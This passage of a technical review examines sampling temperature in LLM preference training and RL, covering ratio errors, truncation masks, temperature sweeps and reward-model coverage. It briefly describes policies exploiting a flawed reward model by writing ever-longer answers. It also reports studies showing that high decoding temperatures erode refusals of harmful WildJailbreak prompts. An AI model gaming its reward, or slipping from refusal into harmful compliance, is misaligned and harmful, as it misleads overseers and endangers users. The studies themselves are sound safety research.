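which removes the unwanted term. Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, write their version of GRPO this way.

A worse error can arise in the ratio that PPO and GRPO use to limit the size of each update, which is a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Before any training, this ratio should be exactly 1. If the software takes the old probability from the sampler, where it is scaled by the temperature T, but computes the new one without scaling, the ratio starts at a value other than 1.

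| Token | Starting ratio, sampled at T = 0.7 | Starting ratio, sampled at T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| B | 2.51 | 0.64 |
| C | 6.43 | 0.38 |

These methods clip the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. Good answers stop raising a token's probability once its ratio exceeds the upper limit, and bad answers stop lowering it once the ratio is below the lower limit. At T = 1.3, bad answers can't lower the probabilities of B and C, but good answers can still raise them, so the distribution tends to flatten. At T = 0.7, good answers can't raise them, but bad answers lower them with 2.5 and 6.4 times the normal weight, which tends to sharpen a distribution that the sampler was already sharpening.

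Training can also use these ratios to correct for the sampling temperature. Multiplying each token's update by p_i/q_i corrects for the temperature used to draw that token, but not for how the preceding text was sampled. The correction is noisy at low temperatures because each rare C gets a weight of more than six.

Scoring at the sampling temperature is simpler, but it trains the model as sampled at that temperature. If the model is deployed at a different temperature, the mismatch occurs at deployment instead of during training.

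### Keeping the truncation mask

Truncation creates a similar error. With top-p at 0.98 and T = 1, the sampler drops C and draws A 90.9% of the time and B 9.1%. C still has a probability of 1% when the responses are scored without truncation. By the formula above, C's logit then falls after promising openings and rises after poor ones, even though the sampler never draws C.

The repair is to store S, the set of tokens that survived truncation at each position, and to compute both the old and the new probabilities over that set alone:

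π_S(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_{j in S} exp(z_j / T)

The software has to store the set because recomputing it later can give a different one. If an update raises A to 98.5%, top-p at 0.98 keeps only A. A recorded answer that contains B would then have zero probability.

If the developer keeps the mask, the rewards carry no information about C. C can then still appear in most long answers if the developer deploys the model without truncation. A model trained with a mask should therefore be deployed with similar truncation.

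*Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a separate, numerical mismatch. The program that generates answers and the program that trains the model give the same token different probabilities because their arithmetic differs. This happens even when temperature, truncation and every other sampling setting match. It is most severe in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny difference can send a token through different parts of the network.

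### Sweeps of deployment temperature

Several studies trained models once and then tested them at a range of temperatures. *TUR-DPO* (2026) compares the win rates of ordinary DPO, PPO and its own DPO variant on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues.

| Deployment temperature | DPO | PPO | TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64.9% | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 63.8% | 66.9% | 66.8% |
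| 0.9 | 61.2% | 64.0% | 65.1% |

All three methods did best at a decoding temperature of 0.5. PPO generates fresh answers throughout training while DPO learns from fixed pairs, so the shared peak suggests that much of the change in performance with temperature comes from decoding itself. The new variant lost 2.8 points between 0.5 and 0.9, compared with 4.3 for DPO and 4.5 for PPO. The training method can therefore affect how much performance drops at higher temperatures, even when the collection temperature stays the same.

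In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the helpfulness part of the same dataset. They compared ordinary DPO with three alternatives: RSO, which selects answers by rejection sampling before applying DPO; a multi-step version, which approaches the target distribution gradually; and a hybrid method, which collects newly labelled answers between rounds. They generated data at T = 1.0 and tested each model at 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, using a larger reward model as the judge.

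Every model scored highest at a test temperature of 0.7. Most scored considerably lower at the other temperatures, but RSO did about equally well at 0.7 and 1.0. The multi-step and hybrid methods beat the other two across the range, and the hybrid's lead over the multi-step method grew at lower temperatures. The study's main results come from testing at 1.0, so they understate how well most of these models could do.

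*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also found that average reward rose and then fell as temperature increased, both for ordinary DPO and for every variant tested. Two of the variants beat DPO at all temperatures, and the penalized models lost less quality across the range. The reward models used as judges matched the dataset's labels on only 67% of test pairs, so small differences between the curves mean little.

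In Xiong and colleagues' experiment the best deployment temperature was 0.7 and the collection temperature was 1.0. This might look like evidence against the mismatch account, but even perfectly matched training need not put the peak at the training temperature. For one-token answers, deploying DPO's ideal policy, π_ref · exp(r/β), at T_d gives

π_ref^(1/T_d) · exp( r / (β T_d) )

Lowering the temperature therefore also weights reward more heavily, as a smaller β would. Reward can keep rising as the temperature falls below the training temperature, until the model's most probable text becomes repetitive or wrong. If the mismatch account is right, the peak should move when the collection temperature changes, but none of these sweeps changed it.

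### Summaries from PPO

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, PPO did worse on Reddit summaries at low temperatures while DPO improved, which seemed at first to be the best evidence of mismatch. On Anthropic's dialogues, however, the methods ranked the same at temperatures of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.25. That result doesn't support the mismatch explanation, though PPO was already last and could not have dropped in the ranking.

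The judge's instructions suggest another explanation. The judge was told to prefer the shorter summary as long as it kept the main idea, and the published examples include PPO summaries that repeat whole sentences from the post. If copying is PPO's most probable behaviour, lowering the temperature would make it more common, and this judge would penalize it. The study doesn't report how often PPO copied at each temperature.

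Rafailov and colleagues provide stronger evidence about PPO at different temperatures, because they also had people compare two outputs of the same model. PPO's summaries sampled at T = 1 won 17% of comparisons against its summaries from T = 0. Against human-written summaries, PPO won 57% of the time at T = 0, but at high temperatures it could do as badly as the original model. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, lowering the temperature from 0.25 to 0 raised PPO's win rate from 23% to 26% and DPO's from 31% to 36%. PPO usually samples at T = 1 during training, so a strong form of the mismatch account would have predicted that lowering the temperature would reduce PPO's win rate.

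These results support deploying at a low temperature for short summaries, where there are few good answers and many ways to make an error. They provide little evidence about the best temperature for collection, since a PPO model trained at T = 0.5 might have done better still at T = 0.

### Training hot and testing cool

Reinforcement-learning experiments come closer to a test because some varied the temperature at which the model generated its training answers. This is often called the rollout temperature, and it serves as the collection temperature.

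Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, sampling 16 answers per prompt for most of the training. They compared rollout temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 early in training. Rewards started higher at 0.6, but training became unstable and scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell. Rewards at 1.2 rose steadily from a lower start and overtook those at 0.6. Higher temperatures again gave better results when the researchers repeated the comparison late in training, although one might expect a strong model to gain more from cooler sampling at that stage.

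Their standard test settings were T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95, and they used similar settings to monitor training. The cooler run therefore matched its test conditions almost exactly and still performed worse. The better run's sampling settings differed greatly from the test settings. With the odds from the three-token example, a sampler at T = 1.2 draws B 13% of the time and C 2%, while the test sampler always draws A.

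GRPO learns from differences in reward among answers to the same prompt, which probably explains much of this. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 answers right in 44% of groups, compared with 7% for a model that solves it 85% of the time. Sampling at a higher temperature produces more mistakes, so the model can keep learning from easy problems. The benefit may not carry over to DPO data, where a judge can often rank two correct answers by other qualities.

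Liu and colleagues caution that the result may depend on the model. They also found that a high temperature only delayed the fall in entropy, and that a penalty for moving away from the reference model did more to prevent it. Their formulas don't include a temperature, so it is unclear whether a scoring error contributed to the instability at 0.6.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of rollout temperatures when training an 8-billion-parameter reward model that writes a critique before giving a score. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a test with 4,000 examples, rose from 76.0% at a temperature of 0.3 to 77.0% at 0.7 and 77.9% at 1.0, and was 77.8% at 1.5. The best result on JudgeBench was also at 1.0, but that test has only 350 examples, so the standard error is about 2.5 points, more than the whole spread between temperatures. Raising the temperature during training helped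 slightly or not at all, and 1.5 did no clear harm.

### Learning the temperature during training

Dang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems at each of three fixed temperatures, on a rising schedule, and with a temperature that the system adjusts as it learns. They tested every model at T = 1.0. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Rollout temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
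|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| 0.9 | 42.0% | 60.8% |
| 1.2 | 41.6% | 61.1% |
| 1.5 | 42.6% | 62.1% |
| Rising from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8% | 59.7% |
| Learned | 44.5% | 63.8% |

The model trained at 0.9 did slightly worse on both measures than the one trained at 1.5. It should have done better if a gap between training and testing temperatures hurt performance.

The adjustable system uses the temperature at which the model would be most likely to produce each answer. In the three-token example, an answer with 180 As, 18 Bs and 2 Cs is most likely at T = 1, and one with 167, 28 and 5 is most likely at about 1.3. After each batch, the system gives more weight to temperatures that make answers with positive advantages more likely, and less to those that make the others more likely. It then draws the next temperature from the higher-weighted candidates, which range from 0.6 to 1.5.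 After a warm-up at 1.0, the temperature settled near 1.3 and drifted down as training continued. The system reuses the model's existing answers, so it adds almost no computation.

The learned temperature beat the best fixed one by 1.9 points on pass@1, which could be luck. Scores on two of the benchmarks move in steps of 3.3 and 2.5 points, which suggests one attempt at each of 30 and 40 problems. Those two benchmarks alone give the average a standard error of about 2 points. With other settings for how quickly the system adapts and how it chooses among candidates, the average ranged from 40.9% to 43.6%, similar to the fixed temperatures' averages. Dang and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks, so the results favour the setting they chose. On a commonsense test with a different model, the learned temperature added about one point over ordinary GRPO.

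Dang and colleagues found that most answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 had their highest likelihood at temperatures well below 1.5, and most answers sampled at 0.9 had theirs well above 0.9. They take this as a sign that moderate temperatures suit good answers. But the result is hard to explain, because long answers sampled at temperature T should, taken together, have a mix of common and rare tokens that is most likely close to T. Truncation could make answers sampled at 1.5 look as if they came from a lower temperature, but it wouldn't make answers sampled at 0.9 look as if they came from a higher one. The software may have sampled and scored the answers differently, and if so, the learned temperatures are difficult to interpret.

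### Whether cooling can replace training

If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model, a developer could skip it and deploy the original at a lower temperature. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, with both versions sampled at temperature 0.6. They also sampled whole answers from the original model in proportion to the fourth power of each answer's probability, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25 applied to the whole answer. On AIME this gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling.

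Always picking the untrained model's top token scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems and 13.3% on the 2025 problems, somewhat better than sampling, but the trained model scored about 23% on both. The two models' top tokens differed at about 4% of positions. Substituting the trained model's token at only those positions, and sampling from the untrained model everywhere else, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Temperature doesn't change how a model ranks tokens, so no deployment temperature could have made the untrained model rank the substituted tokens first.

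### The crossed experiment

No published study appears to have varied collection and deployment temperature together. The studies above each cover one side.

| Study | Training temperatures compared | Deployment temperatures compared |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | None (1.0 throughout) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 |
| *TUR-DPO* | None | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.6, 1.2 | None (0.6) |
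| Dang and colleagues | 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, rising, learned | None (1.0) |

For DPO, a full version might collect pairs at 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 and test each trained model at 0, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Three training runs per collection temperature would give 12 models and 60 evaluations. The experimenter would also run the same five tests on the untrained model to find the temperature at which it performs best. They would use only prompts that yield a usable pair at every collection temperature, tune β separately for each dataset, leave truncation off throughout, and compare all outputs with one fixed set of baseline answers. The same tests could also measure how often each model refuses unsafe requests.

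Write S(T_c, T_d) for the score. The quantity of interest is the interaction:

I = [ S(1.3, 1.3) − S(1.3, 0.7) ] − [ S(0.7, 1.3) − S(0.7, 0.7) ]

A positive value means that a model trained on hot data performs better in hot deployment, relative to its score at 0.7. This would not by itself confirm the mismatch account, because the robustness and avoidance accounts also predict a positive value. The mismatch account further predicts that S(1.3, 0.7) is lower than S(0.7, 0.7), because hot data would be a poor guide to cool use. Robustness training need not cause that loss.

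General sharpening could produce even that pattern. Suppose that training on pairs collected at a high temperature sharpens every token choice as much as lowering the temperature to 0.8 would, and changes nothing else. A model that would have done best at 0.7 now does best at 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. The peak moves towards the collection temperature and the score at 0.7 drops a little, although the model has learned nothing about high-temperature text. To detect this, the experimenter can plot each score against the entropy of the deployed model's token choices instead of T_d. If the curves for different collection temperatures coincide, sharpening explains the shift.

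The experiment needs a large test set. When win rates are near 50% and the four results are independent, the standard error of I is 1/√n for n test questions. With AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions, that is 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than most of the temperature effects measured so far. Reducing it to 1 point would require 10,000 questions. Using the same questions for every model would reduce the error, while differences between training runs would add to it.

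Dang and colleagues could fill part of the grid without further training by testing their existing models, trained at 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, at two or three more temperatures.

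## Whether varied samples make the trained model more robust

The crossed experiment would show whether a model trained on data collected at a high temperature performs better when deployed at a high temperature. "Robust" can also mean behaving well on prompts unlike those in the training data. A reward model trained on varied answers might also be robust in that it scores unusual answers correctly, which would help any model later trained against it.

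No published experiment appears to have collected preference data at several temperatures and then measured any of these three kinds of robustness. The available evidence is indirect and comes from tests that varied the deployment temperature, reinforcement-learning runs, and work that broadened a reward model's training data in other ways.

### Good behaviour at a high deployment temperature

According to the robustness account, chosen answers collected at a high temperature teach a model to recover from improbable tokens. To test this directly, experimenters could replace one token in each of several good answers with an improbable one, then have each trained model finish the answer from there at T = 0. If the model trained on high-temperature data finished well more often, it would have learned to recover. A thinner tail could not explain the result, because the experimenters would insert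 the rare token themselves. They could score the models with Troshin and colleagues' risk measure, which compares success before and after a random token.

The most detailed evidence about high-temperature deployment concerns refusals, which changes to decoding settings can weaken. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. For the prompts each model refused at T = 0, the paper checked whether the model still gave a coherent refusal at higher temperatures. At T = 2.0, the models kept 91.9% of their refusals on average. The table gives the results for WildJailbreak, the largest of the three test sets.

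| Model | Truncation | Refusals kept at T = 2.0 | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 90.7% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 84.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 93.2% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 86.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
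| Llama-3.1-8B | p-less | 92.1% | 98.5% |

The largest model lost the most refusals, but the models are hard to compare because they used different truncation rules. In the three-token example at T = 2.0, top-p 0.8 excludes token C, while top-p 0.95 keeps it. Llama needed p-less sampling, which sets the cut-off automatically, because almost all its output at T = 2.0 was degenerate under the default settings.

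The safeguard first has the model start an answer at T = 0. If the opening matches one on a list of known refusals, the software returns that refusal. Otherwise it discards the opening and samples a new answer at the high temperature. This raised the average share of refusals kept to 98.3%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the models did not refuse at T = 0 still received ordinary high-temperature sampling, and the safeguard typically added 2% to 4% to the response time for those prompts. It offers no protection when a model answers a harmful request at T = 0, and it preserves refusals of harmless requests.

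The share of refusals kept can make high temperatures look more harmful than they are. It covers only prompts that the model refused at T = 0, so it misses answers that became refusals at higher temperatures. Howard and colleagues also report how often Llama correctly refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, it did so 83.8% of the time at T = 1.0, 84.3% at 1.5 and 82.4% at 2.0. Where a model had answered harmlessly at T = 0, only 0.7% to 1.4% of its answers at T = 2.0 were harmful.

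Other studies report more unsafe answers at high temperatures, but the increase starts at different points. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B after only supervised fine-tuning. Up to T = 1.0, its share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on one test set and between 5.2% and 6.4% on another. At T = 1.3, they rose to 8.3% and 14.1%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that even models given extra safety training produced more harmful answers as temperature rose, with a sharp increase above 0.8 on WildJailbreak.

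In *SafeChain* (2025), the safety score of a small DeepSeek reasoning model fell from 30% to below 20% as the sampling temperature rose to 1.2. That score counts a prompt as safe only if every sampled answer is safe, so it can fall simply because answers vary more.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that answers can become less consistent without becoming more harmful. Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts, five times at each of four temperatures. The share of prompts on which a model's five answers did not all receive the same label (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) rose from 5–12% at T = 0 to 13–24% at T = 1.0. Yet full compliance was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature may have been too incoherent to count as compliance.

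This inconsistency could be useful when collecting data, because a pair of the model's own answers must contain one refusal and one non-refusal to teach it to refuse. In tests by Howard and colleagues, ten samples at T = 1.0 included a coherent non-refusal for 3% to 17% of the prompts that a model refused at T = 0, compared with 15% to 38% at T = 2.0. Collecting at a high temperature would therefore produce more pairs that contrast refusing with complying. The two answers in these pairs are also less likely to be very similar, as they were in the pairs that undid refusal training in an experiment by Razin and colleagues.

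The extra pairs would probably come mostly from borderline requests. Larsen found that 89% of copyright requests got inconsistent answers, while answers to self-harm requests were almost entirely consistent. To find out whether the extra pairs help, a developer could train two models, each on safety data collected at a different temperature, and repeat the refusal measurements on both.

### Building variety into the model

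General answer quality also falls at high temperatures. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. At a temperature of 1, the model wrote fluent stories about a doctor but kept reusing the same name. At 1.4, the stories varied more, but many contained non-words and some broke down into fragments of code.

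Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, changes the loss so that the model gives varied answers without a high sampling temperature. DPO's single setting β controls both how varied the policy is and how strongly it favours answers that the reference model finds probable. The new loss gives each its own setting:

L_SPL = −log σ( α · log[ π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ] − β · log[ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

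Here α controls variety and β the pull towards the reference model. With α = β, this is ordinary DPO. The ideal policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp( r(x,y) / α )

Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer to another and the reference model assigns both the same probability. With α = β = 0.1, the ideal policy favours the majority's choice by about a million to 1. Raising α to 0.2 reduces the odds to about 1,000 to 1, and at α = 1 they are 4 to 1, the same as among the raters.

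Raising β to 0.2 in ordinary DPO would also give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in this case. The two methods differ when the reference model assigns the two answers unequal probabilities. If it makes one answer nine times as likely as the other, DPO at β = 0.2 keeps that factor of nine, while the new loss with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 reduces it to three.

In theory, the result is the DPO policy with a temperature of α/β applied to whole answers, which token-by-token sampling cannot reproduce. Slocum and colleagues tested their method on three measures of quality and three of diversity. It gave a better trade-off than raising the token temperature of the DPO model in all nine combinations, and it also beat high-temperature sampling with truncation in six of them. Quality still fell when α was very high, but the output never became mostly nonsense.

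The method also helped on the hardest GSM8K problems, where it needed 84 attempts to match the success rate ordinary DPO reached with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The hard problems were only part of a sample of 200, so the size of the method's advantage on them is uncertain.

These results show that a DPO model can degrade quickly above T = 1. They don't show whether the collection temperature affects how quickly it degrades, because the training data were the same throughout. The results also suggest that a developer who wants varied answers may not need a model that tolerates high temperatures.

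### Good behaviour on unfamiliar prompts

Collecting answers at a higher temperature could help a model generalize, even though it varies only the answers and not the prompts. If all the good answers in the training data follow one template, the model may learn the template, and more varied answers make it more likely to learn what makes them good. To test this, a developer could train models on the same prompts at several collection temperatures, deploy them all at the same temperature, and compare how much their performance drops on unfamiliar prompts.

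In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared performance on familiar and unfamiliar prompts but varied only the deployment temperature. They started with a version of LLaMA-7B that had learned to follow instructions and trained it on general and safety data with four methods, PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and ORPO combines imitation of good answers with a preference term. The researchers also tested best-of-16, in which the starting model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one, with no further training.

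The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful content, first at T = 0.1 and then at T = 1.0. The familiar prompts come from the same dataset as the safety training data, and the other two sets are unfamiliar.

| Method | Familiar prompts | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4% / 19.5% | 57.9% / 58.1% | 91.4% / 91.3% |
| DPO | 1.9% / 1.5% | 12.6% / 11.0% | 2.6% / 2.4% |
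| PPO | 6.1% / 5.2% | 18.0% / 17.9% | 0.4% / 2.0% |
| KTO | 4.5% / 4.0% | 31.2% / 28.6% | 37.1% / 34.3% |
| ORPO | 7.4% / 8.5% | 39.0% / 41.6% | 50.1% / 45.8% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% / 8.0% | 54.0% / 45.3% | 88.1% / 73.9% |

The training method mattered far more than the deployment temperature. On familiar prompts, KTO did slightly better than PPO, and ORPO did slightly worse, but on unfamiliar prompts both did much worse than PPO at either temperature. For the four trained models, raising T to 1.0 changed the results by less than five points and often improved them slightly. This agrees with the OLMo results, where unsafe answers became more common only above T = 1.0.

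The best-of-16 row is the most relevant to collection because rejection sampling would train on these answers, although Janiak and colleagues did not. At T = 0.1, the 16 candidates are nearly alike, so the reward model has little to choose from. At T = 1.0, it selects a safe answer more often, even on unfamiliar prompts. Training data selected at T = 1.0 would therefore contain fewer harmful answers, though most of the answers to DataAdvisor's prompts would still be harmful.

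They also averaged the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data over five qualities, including factuality and safety. As T rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the gap on the first unfamiliar set narrowed from 0.138 to 0.121 for DPO and widened from 0.086 to 0.100 for PPO. These changes are small, and a gap can narrow because a model does worse on familiar prompts.

Some reinforcement-learning experiments varied the temperature used to sample training answers. *T1* (2025) reports that training at T = 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps, while about 1.2 worked better and much higher temperatures harmed results. Adding min-p truncation made collapse more likely and the answers more repetitive. In *Scaling Up RL*, the high-temperature run scored better on AIME problems, which the paper attributes partly to better generalization. However, the model had trained on mathematics, so these were new questions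 of a familiar kind. Neither result shows that varied training answers help with unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

### Reward models and unusual answers

A reward model can be accurate on the answers in its training data and still give the wrong scores to those that a later policy produces. Suppose that the quality of an answer rises steadily from 5 points at 100 words to 10 at 200, then falls to 0 at 400. If all the training answers have between 100 and 150 words, they cover only the rise. A simple reward model that extends this trend in a straight line would give a 400-word answer 20 points. Training a policy against it would then produce longer and longer answers, and past 200 words their quality would fall while their scores kept rising.

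*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more labels of the same kind may not solve the problem. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting model's answers is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's answers, even with unlimited data.

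Their remedy gives more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

w = [ π_now(y_w|x) · π_now(y_l|x) ] / [ π_start(y_w|x) · π_start(y_l|x) ]

They retrain the reward model with these weights and then continue training the policy, without collecting new answers or labels. If the original answers were sampled at a temperature other than 1, the denominator would have to use the probabilities at that temperature.

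In a summarization experiment, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6% with ordinary PPO to 71.7%. But the method also replaces the reference model with the latest policy at each stage, and that change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.01, so the correction to the reward model was slight. The win rates also come from single training runs. Reweighting can't supply kinds of answer that are missing from the data.

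When training Llama 2 in 2023, Meta collected new comparisons of answers from its latest chat models before each round of training, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the chat model changes.

A higher collection temperature might provide some of this coverage in advance. Suppose the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. DPO's ideal policy then has an average score of 1/β, or 4 if β is 0.25. About one in 32,000 of the starting model's answers scores 4 or more. With the higher temperature in the earlier example, which lowered the mean to −1 and raised the standard deviation to 1.5, about one in 2,300 does, so a dataset of 100,000 pairs would contain about 86 such answers instead of 6. Half of the later policy's own answers would score that high, so fresh samples from it would be much more useful.

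The high-scoring answers collected at a high temperature may also be the wrong kind to train on. They contain more rare tokens than usual, while preference training tends to make a policy use fewer of them. A reward model trained on these answers might get better at recognizing garbled text but still overrate fluent answers that are too long or confidently wrong.

Recent work has made reward-model training data more varied in other ways. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used answers from many different language models, plus 78 versions of one model saved during its training. Some of these models fell into repetitive loops, which reduced the quality of the data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches directly for the reward model's mistakes. It trains a policy to write unusual answers that the target reward model scores high and a second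 reward model scores low, then selects those on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. Sampling at a high temperature would find such answers only by chance.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers during PPO. The policy improved faster and did better on XSTest, a separate set of prompts that tests whether a model refuses only when it should. Better reward-model coverage may therefore help the policy on unfamiliar prompts.

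Testing a reward model only on familiar answers can be misleading. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that higher accuracy on familiar data did not necessarily lead to a better policy. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict lost an average of 130 Elo points between their best and final versions, compared with 60 points for judges that gave only a verdict. A 130-point loss means the best version would win about 68% of comparisons with the final one. The difference could arise because the policy's answers change during training, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

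To test the effect of collection temperature directly, researchers would train several reward models on the same prompts and the same number of labels, but with answers sampled at different temperatures. They would then measure every model's accuracy on one shared set of answer pairs, generated by a policy that had already been through several rounds of training. If each reward model were tested on its own kind of data, the one trained on high-temperature answers could look better merely because the answers in its test pairs differed more and were easier to judge.
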